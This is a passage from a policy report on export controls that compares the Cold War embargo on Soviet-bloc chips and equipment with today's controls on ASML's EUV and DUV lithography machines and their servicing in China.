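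Ronneberger's biggest success was with Toshiba. In 1985, for DM 25 million, the Japanese company agreed to supply the equipment and know-how for making 256K memory chips, then the most advanced on the market. East Germany was still having trouble with 64K chips. Toshiba supplied customer service along with the technology. Then, in 1987, the scandal over its subsidiary's propeller machines broke, and Toshiba offered to return 95% of the money if the East Germans destroyed all evidence of the deal, including the chip designs. Ronneberger broke copies of the templates and dissolved them in acid while Toshiba's representatives watched, but he kept the originals.

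The chips were still a commercial disaster. In 1988 a 256K chip cost more than 566 East German marks to make, even before counting hidden subsidies. Similar chips sold in Western Europe for DM 5 to DM 15, or 18 to 54 East German marks at the official rate, so East Germany was spending between 10 and 31 times the world price. It sold the chips to its own factories for 17 marks each, and the state lost about 549 marks on every one.

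Older chips were less of a problem. In July 1985 Ronneberger negotiated with a South Korean company for 50,000 64K chips at about 3 marks each, when the East German manufacturer was charging about 6. The Koreans were willing to print an East German maker's name on the chips. A colleague let slip to the Koreans that the real purpose was to "save face before the Politburo". The 6 marks was a price, and the chips may have cost more to make, but the extra cost of making chips at home still seems to have grown steeply with each generation.

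In September 1988 the East German party leader, Erich Honecker, received the first samples of a one-megabit chip developed by researchers in Dresden and the Carl Zeiss company in Jena. When the chip was shown to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, he asked when mass production would begin, and his embarrassed hosts hurried him away. The East German state collapsed before it started.

### How much of the East German failure was the embargo's doing

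The mark-ups alone can't explain the cost. If every input to a 256K chip had carried the highest mark-up, 80%, the embargo would have made the chip 1.8 times as expensive, but it was at least ten times as expensive. Zatlin blames the bottlenecks of a planned economy, which kept interrupting production, and the difficulty of keeping the factories clean enough.

But the mark-up covers only what Ronneberger managed to buy. The embargo also kept some machines out altogether and discouraged companies like Toshiba from staying. Toshiba's engineers left mid-project, before the factory had learned to produce at a reasonable cost, and nobody knows how much another two years of their help would have raised the yield. This is the best Cold War evidence that losing a supplier's support can hurt a chip factory, but the effect is hard to separate from everything else that was going wrong.

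A comparison with West Germany gives a rough upper limit on the embargo's effect. East German factories began mass-producing 16-bit microprocessors about seven and a half years after the United States and four and a half years after West Germany, which was three years behind the United States without being embargoed. If East Germany would have done no better than its richer neighbour even without the embargo and the failings of central planning, then the two together account for at most four and a half years of the delay, and planning must account for a good share of that.

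A later statistical study found that Stasi espionage helped East German industry as a whole narrow its productivity gap with the West. But espionage was unusually ill-suited to chipmaking, because the technology worth stealing kept changing and the documents never contained what was hardest to learn.

### The scorecards

Unless the table gives a later date, the ratings cover the Soviet Union and East Germany in the mid-1970s, when the bloc was trying hardest to get Western equipment.

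| | Finished chips | Chipmaking equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Immaturity | High | High |
| Concentration | Low | Medium, with weak enforcement |
| Service dependence | Low | Medium, on thin evidence |
| Absorption | Medium: usable at once, slow to copy | Low to medium: worked best at favoured military plants |
| Volume | High: tens of millions a year | Medium: more than 2,500 pieces by the early 1980s |
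| Later | 3–4 years at best; 8–9 for the industry in 1986 | Unknown for single machines; no complete advanced Soviet plant known |
| Fewer | Yes, by a wide margin | Yes, especially testers |
| Worse | Yes | Yes, where the bloc relied on its own copies |
| Dearer | 10–31 times the world price for East German 256K chips | Typically 30–80% |
| Effect of the control itself | Probably a minority of the lag | Slowed and fragmented supply; blocked or interrupted teaching |
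| Confidence | Medium on the lag, low on the control's share | Medium on the diversion, low on its effect |

Finished chips fit the theory badly. Companies in many countries made them, including South Korea, which was outside CoCom, and chips need no servicing, yet the bloc stayed years behind. The quantity of chips the bloc needed and its difficulty making them explain the lag better than the number of suppliers does. Thousands of pieces of equipment leaked through the embargo, but no diverted machine improved a chip factory as much as one milling machine could improve a propeller shop.

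## What economic studies and captured records show

Most of the evidence about Soviet computers, machine tools and chips comes from Western analysts, but some Eastern bloc files are also available. A KGB insider leaked records of the Soviet programme for acquiring Western technology, and the database in which the Stasi logged its informants' reports survived the end of East Germany. Economists have also searched Soviet output statistics for the effect of Western machinery. Nobody collected this evidence to measure the embargo, so each source covers a slightly different question.

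### The Soviet acquisition records

In the early 1980s an engineer in Directorate T, the KGB's technology branch, passed a large collection of its documents to French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell. France shared them with the United States. In September 1985 the Office of the Secretary of Defense published many of their figures in a white paper, *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*.

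The records describe a formal system for ordering Western technology. Design bureaus in 12 industries told the Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated all Soviet weapons development, which Western machines and documents they wanted. The commission approved requests, set a maximum price and assigned them to the KGB, military intelligence, the foreign trade ministry or another collector. It set aside about half a billion roubles a year for this, worth roughly $1.4 billion in 1980. One request from the early 1980s was for an American machine that tested memory chips, the kind of equipment the bloc's chip factories lacked most. Soviet collectors obtained one, and copying its design saved engineers several hundred man-years of work.

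For the five years from 1976 to 1980, the totals were large:

- Collectors fully met more than 3,500 requests, about half of them from the electronics and communications industries.
- They gathered more than 30,000 pieces of hardware, and Soviet military projects used about half of them.
- They gathered more than 400,000 technical documents, and the projects used about a fifth.
- The ministries claimed to have saved 1.4 billion roubles in research costs.

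Soviet evaluators rated only 5% to 10% of the fulfilled requests as most significant for military research. The intelligence services, including those of Eastern Europe, met about 90% of these most significant requests.

Each year collectors met about a third of the open requests, wholly or in part. The Pentagon took this as a strong sign that Western security and export controls were having an effect. The rate is also one of the few direct measures of delay. If every request had the same one-in-three chance each year, the average wait would be three years, and (2/3)^3, or about 30%, of requests would still be open after three. In practice collectors must have met the easy requests quickly and left the hard ones open for much longer. The rate reflects company secrecy and counterintelligence as well as export controls.

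Soviet officials estimated that documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter had saved them five years of development and more than a thousand man-years. They put the savings on other projects at up to five years for those in early research and up to two years for those closer to completion. Yet the Pentagon found that the Soviet Union took about as long as before to bring a new weapon into service, because Soviet designers had used the time they saved to build better weapons. They had also spent less on research. The leaks therefore did more to improve Soviet weapons and reduce their cost than to speed up their delivery.

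The Pentagon admitted that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings, but it considered the totals conservative, partly because the ministries counted each saving only in the year of acquisition. Both the collectors and the ministries had reason to report success, and the Pentagon was publishing the figures to win support for tighter controls. It also wrote that virtually every Soviet military research project benefited from Western technology. There were more than 5,000 such projects a year by the early 1980s, so some of the benefits must have been very small.

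The records also cast some doubt on the 1976 Bucy report's claim that a buyer learns little from a finished product. Most Soviet requests for "technology" seem to have been for hardware alone. In the late 1970s Soviet collectors obtained about 700 embargoed civilian-military products a year, mainly for manufacturing, inspection and testing. The Pentagon concluded that protecting such equipment mattered as much as protecting the know-how behind it. This is closer to the Bucy report's position than it looks, because some of the machines probably completed Soviet production lines, which makes them keystone equipment in the report's terms. Copying also worked best on designs simple enough to take apart. The Pentagon expected newer chips to be too hard to copy, because copyists would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and then master the manufacturing process.

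Lind and Mastanduno report a Defense Department calculation, based on the Farewell documents, that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The calculation attributes the whole change to acquisitions, although the Soviet Union was also doing its own research. It is also hard to reconcile with the CIA's 1986 estimate that Soviet semiconductors were eight to nine years behind. The Pentagon may have been referring to the best military chips and the CIA to the whole industry.

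### What Western machinery added to Soviet output

Economists studied the question with production functions, which relate an industry's output to the labour and capital it uses. Researchers can enter Western and Soviet machinery separately to estimate how much an extra rouble of each adds to output. In the mid-1970s the American economists Donald Green and Herbert Levine did this and found Western machinery far more productive.

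Weitzman (1979) disagreed in *Technology Transfer to the USSR*. He estimated production functions for 1960 to 1975, for Soviet industry as a whole and for chemicals, petroleum and machinery. The extra output from Western capital did not differ significantly from that of other capital, and he found it very hard to detect any influence of Western technology in the aggregate figures.

This finding is weaker than "Western machinery made no difference". Suppose, with invented numbers, that Western machines make up 2% of the capital stock and are twice as productive as Soviet ones. Their extra productivity is then equivalent to another 2% of capital. If a 1% increase in capital raises output by a third of 1%, industrial output ends up about 0.7% higher. Over 15 years, that adds less than 0.05 percentage points to annual growth, which is too little for any statistical test on 16 annual figures to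 detect reliably.

Brada and Hoffman argued that earlier studies had looked for the gain in the wrong place, because Western machinery mattered mainly by raising the productivity of the Soviet workers and machines around it. Their estimates showed such an effect. One would expect this of keystone equipment, since one special grinder can make all the ordinary machines on its line more useful. A researcher who counts only the grinder's direct output will miss most of its value.

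These economists all studied machinery that the Soviet Union imported, most of which CoCom allowed, so their estimates can't show what the forbidden machines would have added. A low return on permitted imports might mean that Soviet factories used foreign machines badly, or that CoCom had blocked the best ones. The estimates are therefore better evidence of how well Soviet factories used foreign machines than of what the embargo denied them.

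The economist Philip Hanson, whose 1981 book is the standard study of Soviet technology imports, concluded, according to Lind and Mastanduno, that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it helped to delay Soviet progress. This was a specialist's judgement, and he did not estimate the delay in years.

### Stasi files and East German productivity

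The most careful statistical work on the Cold War technology contest concerns espionage. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates that the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War if East Germany had not spied on Western industry. Productivity here means total factor productivity, or how much an industry produces from given amounts of labour and capital.

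Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, the working-paper version, describe the data and method in detail. For every item that an informant sent from the West, the Stasi recorded the date, the source and some keywords. The database holds 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989. The study proceeded in three steps:

1. They used the 2,000 most common keywords to assign items to 16 industrial sectors.
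2. They calculated the productivity gap between West and East Germany in each sector.
3. They tested whether the items that a sector received over three years, relative to its output, predicted a narrower gap three years later. They allowed for patenting, the size of the initial gap, lasting differences between sectors and shocks common to all of them.

Each extra item per million euros of output narrowed the gap by about 5% (0.049 on a logarithmic scale). The inflow typically varied by 1.4 items, and an increase of that size narrowed the gap by about 7% (0.049 × 1.4 = 0.069).

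The Stasi chose its targets, so if it spied hardest in sectors that were about to catch up anyway, espionage would get credit for progress it had not caused. Glitz and Meyersson checked this by using only variation from informants already active in 1970, and then variation from productive informants who stopped reporting. Both estimates were larger than the original one. Glitz and Meyersson also compared West Germany with 18 other developed economies that never saw the Stasi's material, and found that East German espionage did not predict a narrowing of the productivity gap with any of them.

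Espionage helped East German industry, but most of its productivity gap with West Germany remained. The working paper puts West German industry at about 2.9 times the productivity of East German industry in 1989, which makes the East's level 35% of the West's. Without espionage, the 13.3% loss would have lowered that ratio to 30%. The working paper's own estimate of the loss was smaller, equivalent to a ratio about 6% lower.

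Only a few items mattered much. From 1980 Stasi evaluators graded the incoming material, and they rated just 2.8% of the graded items "very valuable". These had by far the largest effect on productivity, while the many items rated "average" had no detectable effect. The grading was imperfect, since some items rated "low value" also seemed to help. In the Soviet records, too, only 5% to 10% of fulfilled requests were in the top class. An embargo that stops 90% of leaks may therefore achieve little if the most valuable items still get through.

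The gains were also larger in sectors that were already close to the West German frontier. In the quarter of cases with the smallest gaps, one extra item per million euros of output narrowed the gap by 0.39 on the logarithmic scale. The figure fell to 0.13 in the second quarter, 0.07 in the third and 0.03 in the quarter furthest behind, where the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Engineers could use a stolen document about a Western process if they already nearly understood it, but mostly could not if they were far behind. This is the best quantitative evidence from the Cold War on the absorption of foreign technology.

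About two-thirds of the items that could be assigned to a sector went to computers and electronics. The productivity gap with West Germany in that sector still grew, from 376% in 1972 to 416% in 1989, but the working paper estimates that it would have reached 562% without espionage. This means East German electronics had about 19% of West German productivity in 1989 and would have had about 15% without espionage.

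Espionage also hurt innovation at home. Sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents, and the Soviet decision to copy IBM mainframes seems to have similarly crowded out original work.

The study measures leaks of information rather than the embargo on machines, but one of its tests bears on the embargo. If stolen information replaced goods that East Germany could not import, it should have helped most in the sectors where imports were scarcest. Instead, the effect was about the same whether the import gap was large or small. One explanation suggested in the study is that two effects may have cancelled out, because documents are also more useful to a factory that has the imported machine. The result therefore neither confirms nor rules out that the embargo hurt.

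### How far the allies held together

CoCom needed its members to refuse the same goods, but trade figures suggest that they did so unevenly. *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023), a Hoover History Lab study, reports that American sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union in the late 1970s and early 1980s were lower than those of West Germany, France or Japan. The critical pamphlet *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* says that some 40% of American industrial exports needed a licence, and complains that Washington's limits were far tighter in practice than those of its allies.

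These comparisons are weak evidence that the allies broke the embargo. An advanced product is not necessarily an embargoed one, and Washington restricted some goods that the committee let the allies sell. American trade with the Soviet Union was also unusual, since about 85% of it was farm goods that needed no licence. The hidden sales that investigators later found, such as the French metal-forming presses and the Toshiba propeller machines, are better evidence.

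Lind and Mastanduno judge that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow list. During the détente of the 1970s, members asked for many more exceptions, and some ignored the rules. Trade with the Warsaw Pact was never more than about 10% of the members' total trade, so the temptation to sell should have been manageable, but a Soviet contract could matter a great deal to an individual company. Each breach also gave the next seller an excuse. French officials defended their sales of milling machines by saying that the machines were only slightly above the permitted level and that CoCom "did not work very well".

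The controls also hurt the economies of the countries that imposed them. A 1987 review by the National Academies estimated that they had cost the American economy $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. The estimate depends on guesses about sales that never took place, so it is no more reliable than the estimates of Soviet gains. By the time of the Academies' next major review, in 1991, the Soviet bloc was breaking up, and the panel wanted export controls to shift towards preventing the spread of weapons to other countries.

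### The absorption argument

The main rival explanation of the Soviet lag is that the Soviet economy could not use the technology it obtained. Lind and Mastanduno make the fullest recent case for this. Like the CIA, they blame output quotas, but they also point out that Soviet managers answered to planners instead of customers or competitors. Factories had few direct links with one another, so a plant that needed an unusual part or material for an imported machine often had nowhere to get it. Little technology passed between the favoured military sector and civilian industry.

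Hanson found that in the chemical industry, imported plants led to more imports instead of Soviet copies, and managers were reluctant to run the plants unaided. When one British exporter's manual told operators to open a valve, the Soviet customer made the company specify that they should use both hands and turn it three times anticlockwise.

*Selling the Russians the Rope?* (Gustafson 1981), a RAND Corporation study, found that importing advanced technology did not by itself enable the Soviet Union to innovate independently. Moscow was reforming its management of research while buying Western equipment, but the two efforts were largely unconnected. Gustafson advised officials to scrutinize the claimed benefits of wider controls as long as Soviet innovation policy remained so ineffective.

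Levin and colleagues write that even studies designed to find an effect of controls on Soviet technology found no substantial one. Their own evidence is mostly the timing. Washington relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them about ten years later, but the gap between the United States and the Soviet Union did not close in the years between. They also point out that a modern computer centre in 1985 needed hardware and software engineers, data analysts, technical managers, trainers and suppliers, which were harder to get than the machines.

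The timing argument is not strong. CoCom kept controlling the most advanced goods throughout the 1970s, so the decade does not show what would have happened in an open market. The argument also conflicts with the Pentagon's claim that the Soviet Union roughly halved the American lead in microelectronics from the mid-1970s. Both can be true only if the Soviet military's chips improved while the wider Soviet economy stood still. Levin and colleagues object to broad controls but accept that short, specialised lists can delay access to particular technologies.

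Other evidence suggests that the embargo held the Soviet bloc back by years. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked, but his range is plausible beside the East German comparison, in which the embargo and central planning together could account for at most four and a half years of the delay in microprocessors. The Soviet Union's long wait for a supercomputer and its failure to get a complete modern chip factory are also hard to explain without the embargo, since Soviet officials wanted both and Western companies could have supplied them.

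Much of the dispute comes from treating the Soviet lag as a single problem, when the military and civilian industry were in different positions. Poor absorption explains why the economy stayed behind despite having so many Western machines and documents, but one more machine could still have been useful. The military had first claim on money, equipment and the best engineers, so it could use a good machine when it got one, and it needed so few that smugglers could often supply them. Civilian industry needed far more than smugglers could carry and would have used much of it badly. The embargo therefore had its clearest effect on the narrow range of goods that a favoured Soviet user could have put to work but that spies and smugglers could not deliver.

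If that is right, Hanson, Gustafson, and Lind and Mastanduno disagree less than they seem to. The embargo probably gained the West a few years in some military technologies, and the wider Soviet lag had mostly domestic causes. Nobody has measured the gain with any precision. The lesson also depends on how well the buyer absorbs foreign technology, and Lind and Mastanduno stress that Chinese companies do this far better than Soviet ones did.

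### The Cold War scorecards and a verdict

The five factors cannot be separated cleanly using three product families bought by one command economy. The table has only seven cases, several of the ratings are based on thin evidence, and the factors overlap. Supercomputers, for example, were both new and made by very few companies. The verdicts in the last row are therefore judgements about which explanations best fit the record.

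| Case | Immaturity | Concentration | Service dependence | Absorption | Volume | Effect of the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Probably a minority of a 7–8 year lag |
| Supercomputers | High | High | Medium, on thin evidence | Medium | Low | No imports from 1976 to at least 1985 |
| Minicomputers and personal computers | Medium; low for personal computers by 1984 | Low | Low | Medium | High | Small |
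| Bearing grinders | Medium | Probably high | Unknown | Medium | Low or medium | About ten years without the machine |
| Propeller machines | Medium | Medium, weakly enforced | High at installation | Medium | Low | At most four years; over by 1984 |
| Finished chips | High | Low | Low | Medium | High | Probably a minority of a lag of 3–9 years |
| Chipmaking equipment | High | Medium, weakly enforced | Medium, on thin evidence | Low to medium | Medium | Slower, patchy supply; little teaching |
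| **Verdict** | **Unsupported** | **Supported** | **Untestable** | **Supported** | **Unsupported on its own** | |

Concentration has the most support of the three conditions. The Soviet Union went longest without Cray supercomputers and Bryant grinders, the only two cases rated high for concentration. Equipment got through where more companies could sell it or their governments enforced the rules weakly. The support is still modest, because the rating for grinders is uncertain and nobody knows how much longer that embargo would have lasted if Washington had not licensed the sale.

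A technology's immaturity does not explain how well the embargo held. Supercomputers, chips and chipmaking equipment were all new and changing fast, but of these the embargo held firmly only for supercomputers. The grinders used a more settled technology and stayed out of reach for just as long. Rapid change, as in memory chips, made each year of delay more valuable but did not make the delay longer.

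The record contains almost no evidence of how much capability depends on a supplier's continued service. The bloc mostly ran copied or smuggled machines, which came without the maker's support. Suppliers did withdraw from the East German chip project and the Leningrad propeller shop, but nobody recorded how the same equipment performed with and without their help.

The ratings in the table are too similar to show how much absorption mattered, so the conclusion about it rests on other evidence. Personal computers stayed scarce after most controls on them had ended, the imported memory factory in Yerevan produced very little, and stolen information helped mainly the East German sectors near the technological frontier. This evidence suggests that absorption explains more of the general lag than the embargo does.

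Order size alone did not determine what leaked. The propeller machines and the supercomputers were both small orders, but only the propeller machines got through. Smugglers never filled a large order, but Soviet factories could not fill one either, so the shortfall cannot be credited entirely to the embargo. Volume does seem to matter in combination with concentration, since the two small orders probably had different outcomes because of the number of sellers and how strictly their governments policed them.

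## Lithography machines and their servicing

Of the conditions for denying capability, the Cold War record best supports concentration of supply, which is highest today in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. ASML is the only seller of EUV machines, and it says it has never sold one to China. Chinese factories have bought hundreds of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, use the best ones to make advanced chips, and rely on ASML's staff and parts to keep them running. Governments can therefore control EUV sales, DUV sales and DUV servicing separately, with very different prospects for each.

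### How an EUV machine prints a chip

A lithography machine prints finer lines if its light has a shorter wavelength or its optics gather a wider cone of light. Engineers write this as:

smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures the width of the cone of light, and k depends on how well the factory runs the process. For a single exposure, k can't go below 0.25, and 0.3 is a realistic value. The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) and have a numerical aperture of 1.35, which gives 0.3 × 193 / 1.35 = 43 nm. Standard EUV machines use 13.5 nm light and have a numerical aperture of 0.33, which gives 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33 = 12 nm.

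Light of 13.5 nm is hard to make and harder to steer. The machine works like this:

1. A generator releases droplets of molten tin into a vacuum chamber, 50,000 every second.
2. A carbon dioxide laser hits each droplet twice. The first pulse flattens it, and the second turns it into a plasma at about 200,000 °C, which gives off EUV light.
3. A curved mirror collects the light, and more mirrors shape it into a beam. Glass and air both absorb EUV, so the machine has no lenses and keeps the whole path in a vacuum.
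4. The beam bounces off the mask, the plate that carries the circuit pattern. The mask is also a mirror, with absorbing material where the wafer should stay dark.
5. The last set of mirrors shrinks the pattern to a quarter of its size and focuses it on the wafer, which has a coating of photoresist.
6. The wafer and mask move in step so that the beam scans one field of the wafer, and then the machine moves on to the next field.

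Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, and it still absorbs about 30% of the light. If the light bounces eleven times between the plasma and the wafer, only about 2% (0.7^11) reaches the wafer. The photoresist needs a fixed dose, so a machine with a weak source exposes wafers more slowly.

ASML built its first working prototype of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with the technology came only in 2019, after billions of euros of research, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Nikon and Canon, ASML's Japanese rivals, built experimental EUV tools and then gave up. Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in ASML in 2012 to help pay for the work. An EUV machine now costs about $250 million and is roughly the size of a school bus.

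ASML itself depends on single suppliers. Zeiss, a German company, makes the mirrors, which take months to produce, and Trumpf, also German, makes the laser. Cymer, a Californian company that ASML bought in 2013, works on the light source. The United States claims the right to control exports by ASML, a Dutch company, because its machines contain American technology such as Cymer's.

Even a handful of EUV machines would be useful, because each can print many AI chips. Suppose one machine handles 150 wafers an hour for 70% of the year, each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, and each wafer holds 60 large chips, half of which work. The machine makes 150 × 8,760 × 0.7 = 920,000 exposures a year, enough for 46,000 wafers and about 1.4 million good chips. That is roughly the number of Nvidia H20s that Chinese companies once had on order. A factory also needs a great many other machines, but in the quantity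 a buyer needs, EUV machines are closer to the Leningrad propeller mills than to finished chips. The size of the order therefore does little to protect this control, which has to rely on there being a single seller and on the buyer's need for that seller's help.

### China's EUV programme

In 2018 Washington began pressing the Dutch government to block sales of EUV machines to China, and ASML told Reuters that no Chinese customer has ever bought one. The only serious challenge to that record came in June 2026, when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that an EUV machine could be operating in China (Gore-Langton 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). ASML denied it, and Washington has published no evidence for the claim. The Dutch foreign trade minister told parliament in July that the authorities had no grounds for enforcement action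 at the time (Sjoerdsma 2026, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*).

China is trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had not made any working chips. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James 2026) still found none in August 2026.

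Former ASML engineers built the prototype, some of them under false names. People who knew the project told Reuters that reverse-engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. China's recruiters had offered semiconductor experts abroad signing bonuses of at least 3 million yuan ($420,000). One recruit, Lin Nan, used to run ASML's light source technology, and his team in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. The Bucy task force worried most about know-how that people teach each other, and an export licence can't cover what a retired engineer remembers. Court judgments have been little help either. ASML won $845 million in 2019 against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, who then filed for bankruptcy and still operates in Beijing with government support.

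The hardware is partly Western too. The project salvages parts from older ASML machines, buys other parts second-hand through intermediaries that hide the final buyer, and uses restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates disassemble and reassemble lithography parts while a camera films each desk. The optics are the weak point, because the researchers have struggled to obtain any comparable to Zeiss's.

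The Chinese government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Neither date is for mass production. ASML took 18 years to go from its first prototype to commercial chips. Chinese engineers would reach that point in 2037 if they needed two-thirds of that time, and in 2031 if they needed a third. The shorter time is not absurd, since they know the method works and have some of the people who made it work.

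The light source suggests how much work remains. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt prototype and claimed that 90% of it was Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production. ASML's production machines have sources of several hundred watts. A 15-watt source takes 30 times as long as a 450-watt one to deliver the same dose, so a machine that printed 150 wafers an hour with the stronger source would print fewer than ten with the weaker one. Langdao Silex may not supply the Shenzhen project, and nobody has published the output of that project's light source.

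The EUV control has therefore denied China the machine for all seven years that chipmakers have used it commercially, and probably will for several more. Almost all of this denial is due to the control, because Chinese chipmakers buy nearly everything else ASML will sell them. The control may also have led China to build its prototype sooner, since the state programme behind it began soon after the American pressure started, about six years before the Reuters report.

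### Printing fine lines with older machines

An immersion DUV machine shines laser light through lenses and then through a thin layer of water on the wafer. The water lets the optics use a wider cone of light than they could in air. The machine still can't print lines closer than about 43 nm in one exposure, so a factory that wants finer ones uses multiple patterning. It prints every second line, etches those lines into the wafer, coats the wafer again and prints the lines in between. Two rounds give about 21 nm and four give about 11 nm, which an EUV machine reaches in one. Some versions of multiple patterning replace part of the extra printing with extra deposition and etching, but all of them have to align each round with the last to within a few nanometres.

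In a Dutch parliamentary exchange (Dassen and Klever 2024, *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel*), the MP Laurens Dassen argued that Chinese companies could do this only with very advanced American etching machines, which Washington let them buy until October 2022. The minister, Reinette Klever, declined to discuss it.

Extra rounds reduce the yield. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a phone chip has ten layers too fine for a single DUV exposure, and that each round of printing and etching spoils 1% of the chips:

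- with EUV the ten layers take ten rounds, and 0.99^10, or 90%, of the chips survive them;
- with DUV they take forty rounds, and 0.99^40, or 67%, survive.

The DUV factory also uses four times as many exposures, so each exposure yields 5.4 times fewer good chips. If each round spoils 3% of the chips, the yields are 74% and 30%, and the gap is tenfold. (DUV machines work faster than EUV ones, which narrows it a little.)

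Large chips have lower yields because they have more area for a fault to land on. At a 1% loss per round, an AI chip with six times the area of that phone chip would have a yield of 55% with EUV and 9% with DUV. Designers recover some of the loss by switching off faulty parts of a chip and selling the rest. Even so, a foundry that can make a good phone chip with DUV may find a good AI chip very expensive to make.

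In 2023 Huawei launched a phone with a processor that SMIC, China's leading foundry, had made on a 7-nanometre process without EUV. (Names like "7-nanometre" identify generations and don't measure any part of the chip.) TSMC also made its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV, in 2018, so the EUV control doesn't explain SMIC's five-year lag. The control's effect appears in the next generation. TSMC began mass-producing 5-nanometre chips with EUV in 2020, and the SMIC process behind Huawei's best phone chip of late 2025 was still less dense than TSMC's 5-nanometre process.

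In *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*, the investment consultancy Capstone considers the method uneconomic for most chipmakers but thinks state backing lets SMIC bear the higher costs and lower yields. State money can pay for wasted wafers but can't add machine hours, so the EUV control limits the quantity of advanced chips as well as raising their cost. The people who described the Shenzhen project to Reuters said export restrictions had constrained Huawei's production of advanced chips. They were close to the Chinese programme, so their account is better evidence than an American official's claim would be.

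### China's stock of DUV machines

China has about 343 of ASML's immersion machines, according to *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Chinese companies bought many of these machines before the Dutch rules took effect. The Netherlands began requiring licences for some advanced immersion models on 1 September 2023 and extended the requirement to the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i on 7 September 2024. Officials judge each application separately, so the requirement is not a ban.

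ASML's sales to China have continued. According to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* (Quell, 2026), ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, and its third-quarter sales were a record €11.7 billion. A 20% share of that quarter would be about €2.3 billion, including simpler machines and servicing.

Chinese-made immersion machines exist but are scarce. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* reported in July 2026 that a state-owned Shanghai company, Aishengna, had started production. The Information, a technology news site, reported a plan for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. James compares the five with ASML's 130 a year. Potkin's source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. JPMorgan's analysts told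 clients that making a handful of machines is different from making ones that print thousands of wafers accurately, quickly and without breaking down.

Calling China's DUV machines "home-grown" may also be generous. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the flagship Chinese DUV machine uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML. That machine is linked to the start-up Yuliangsheng, whose teams Aishengna has absorbed. If the production models need the same lenses, the number China can build depends on how many lenses it can salvage or divert. Poor optics also hold back China's EUV prototype. The most important chokepoint in lithography may be the German lenses and mirrors, and a control on whole machines keeps them from China only as long as nobody strips old machines for parts.

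China buys no EUV machines, so its share of ASML's immersion machines must be higher than its 20% share of all sales. If it buys a third of the 130, that is about 43 a year, twice what Aishengna hopes to make in 2027. A complete ban on DUV sales would therefore slow the growth of Chinese chipmaking, but it would leave the 343 machines in place and come several years too late to deny China 7-nanometre chips.

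### What ASML's engineers do

A ban on servicing could reach machines already sold to China, which a sales ban can't. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of other tools, keep full-time staff at Chinese factories to do preventive maintenance, recalibrate the machines and replace worn parts, including the laser that makes the DUV light. A factory tries to run its machines day and night, so it soon loses wafers if small faults go uncorrected.

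Nobody knows how quickly the machines would fail without this help. ChinaTalk cites experts who think all of them could be unusable within a year. FDD Action (2026), a group campaigning for a ban, says a ban could make Huawei's fleet obsolete within a few years. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says other technicians could take over and China would build an independent repair industry, which would permanently end ASML's influence. FDD Action and ASML both have a stake in their forecasts, since campaigners want the ban to look powerful and ASML wants to keep the business.

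The main argument for Fouquet's view is that most of the engineers who repair ASML's machines in China are Chinese, hired locally or employed by subcontractors, and would still be there if ASML left. Specialists fly in from the Netherlands only for some jobs. A Chinese factory could hire the local engineers the next day at a higher salary.

Parts would be harder to replace. Cymer and its Japanese competitor Gigaphoton supply the lasers, though a Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might provide a substitute. Unauthorised copies of many parts are already on sale. Lenses seem harder to replace than lasers, judging by those that Chinese machine builders use themselves. ASML's software updates and calibration methods probably fall between the two. According to ChinaTalk, China would probably cope without Tokyo Electron, but losing ASML's machines could stop its advanced chipmaking for some years.

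If Aishengna makes its planned 20 machines in 2027, it could replace about 6% of China's stock of 343 that year. A service ban that disabled fewer than 6% of the machines a year would leave the total about the same, though with worse machines. If it disabled 30%, China would lose about 100 machines in the first year and replace a fifth of them. Factories would strip disabled machines for parts to repair the others, so losses would be smaller at first than later. The forecasts range from well above 6% a year to perhaps below it.

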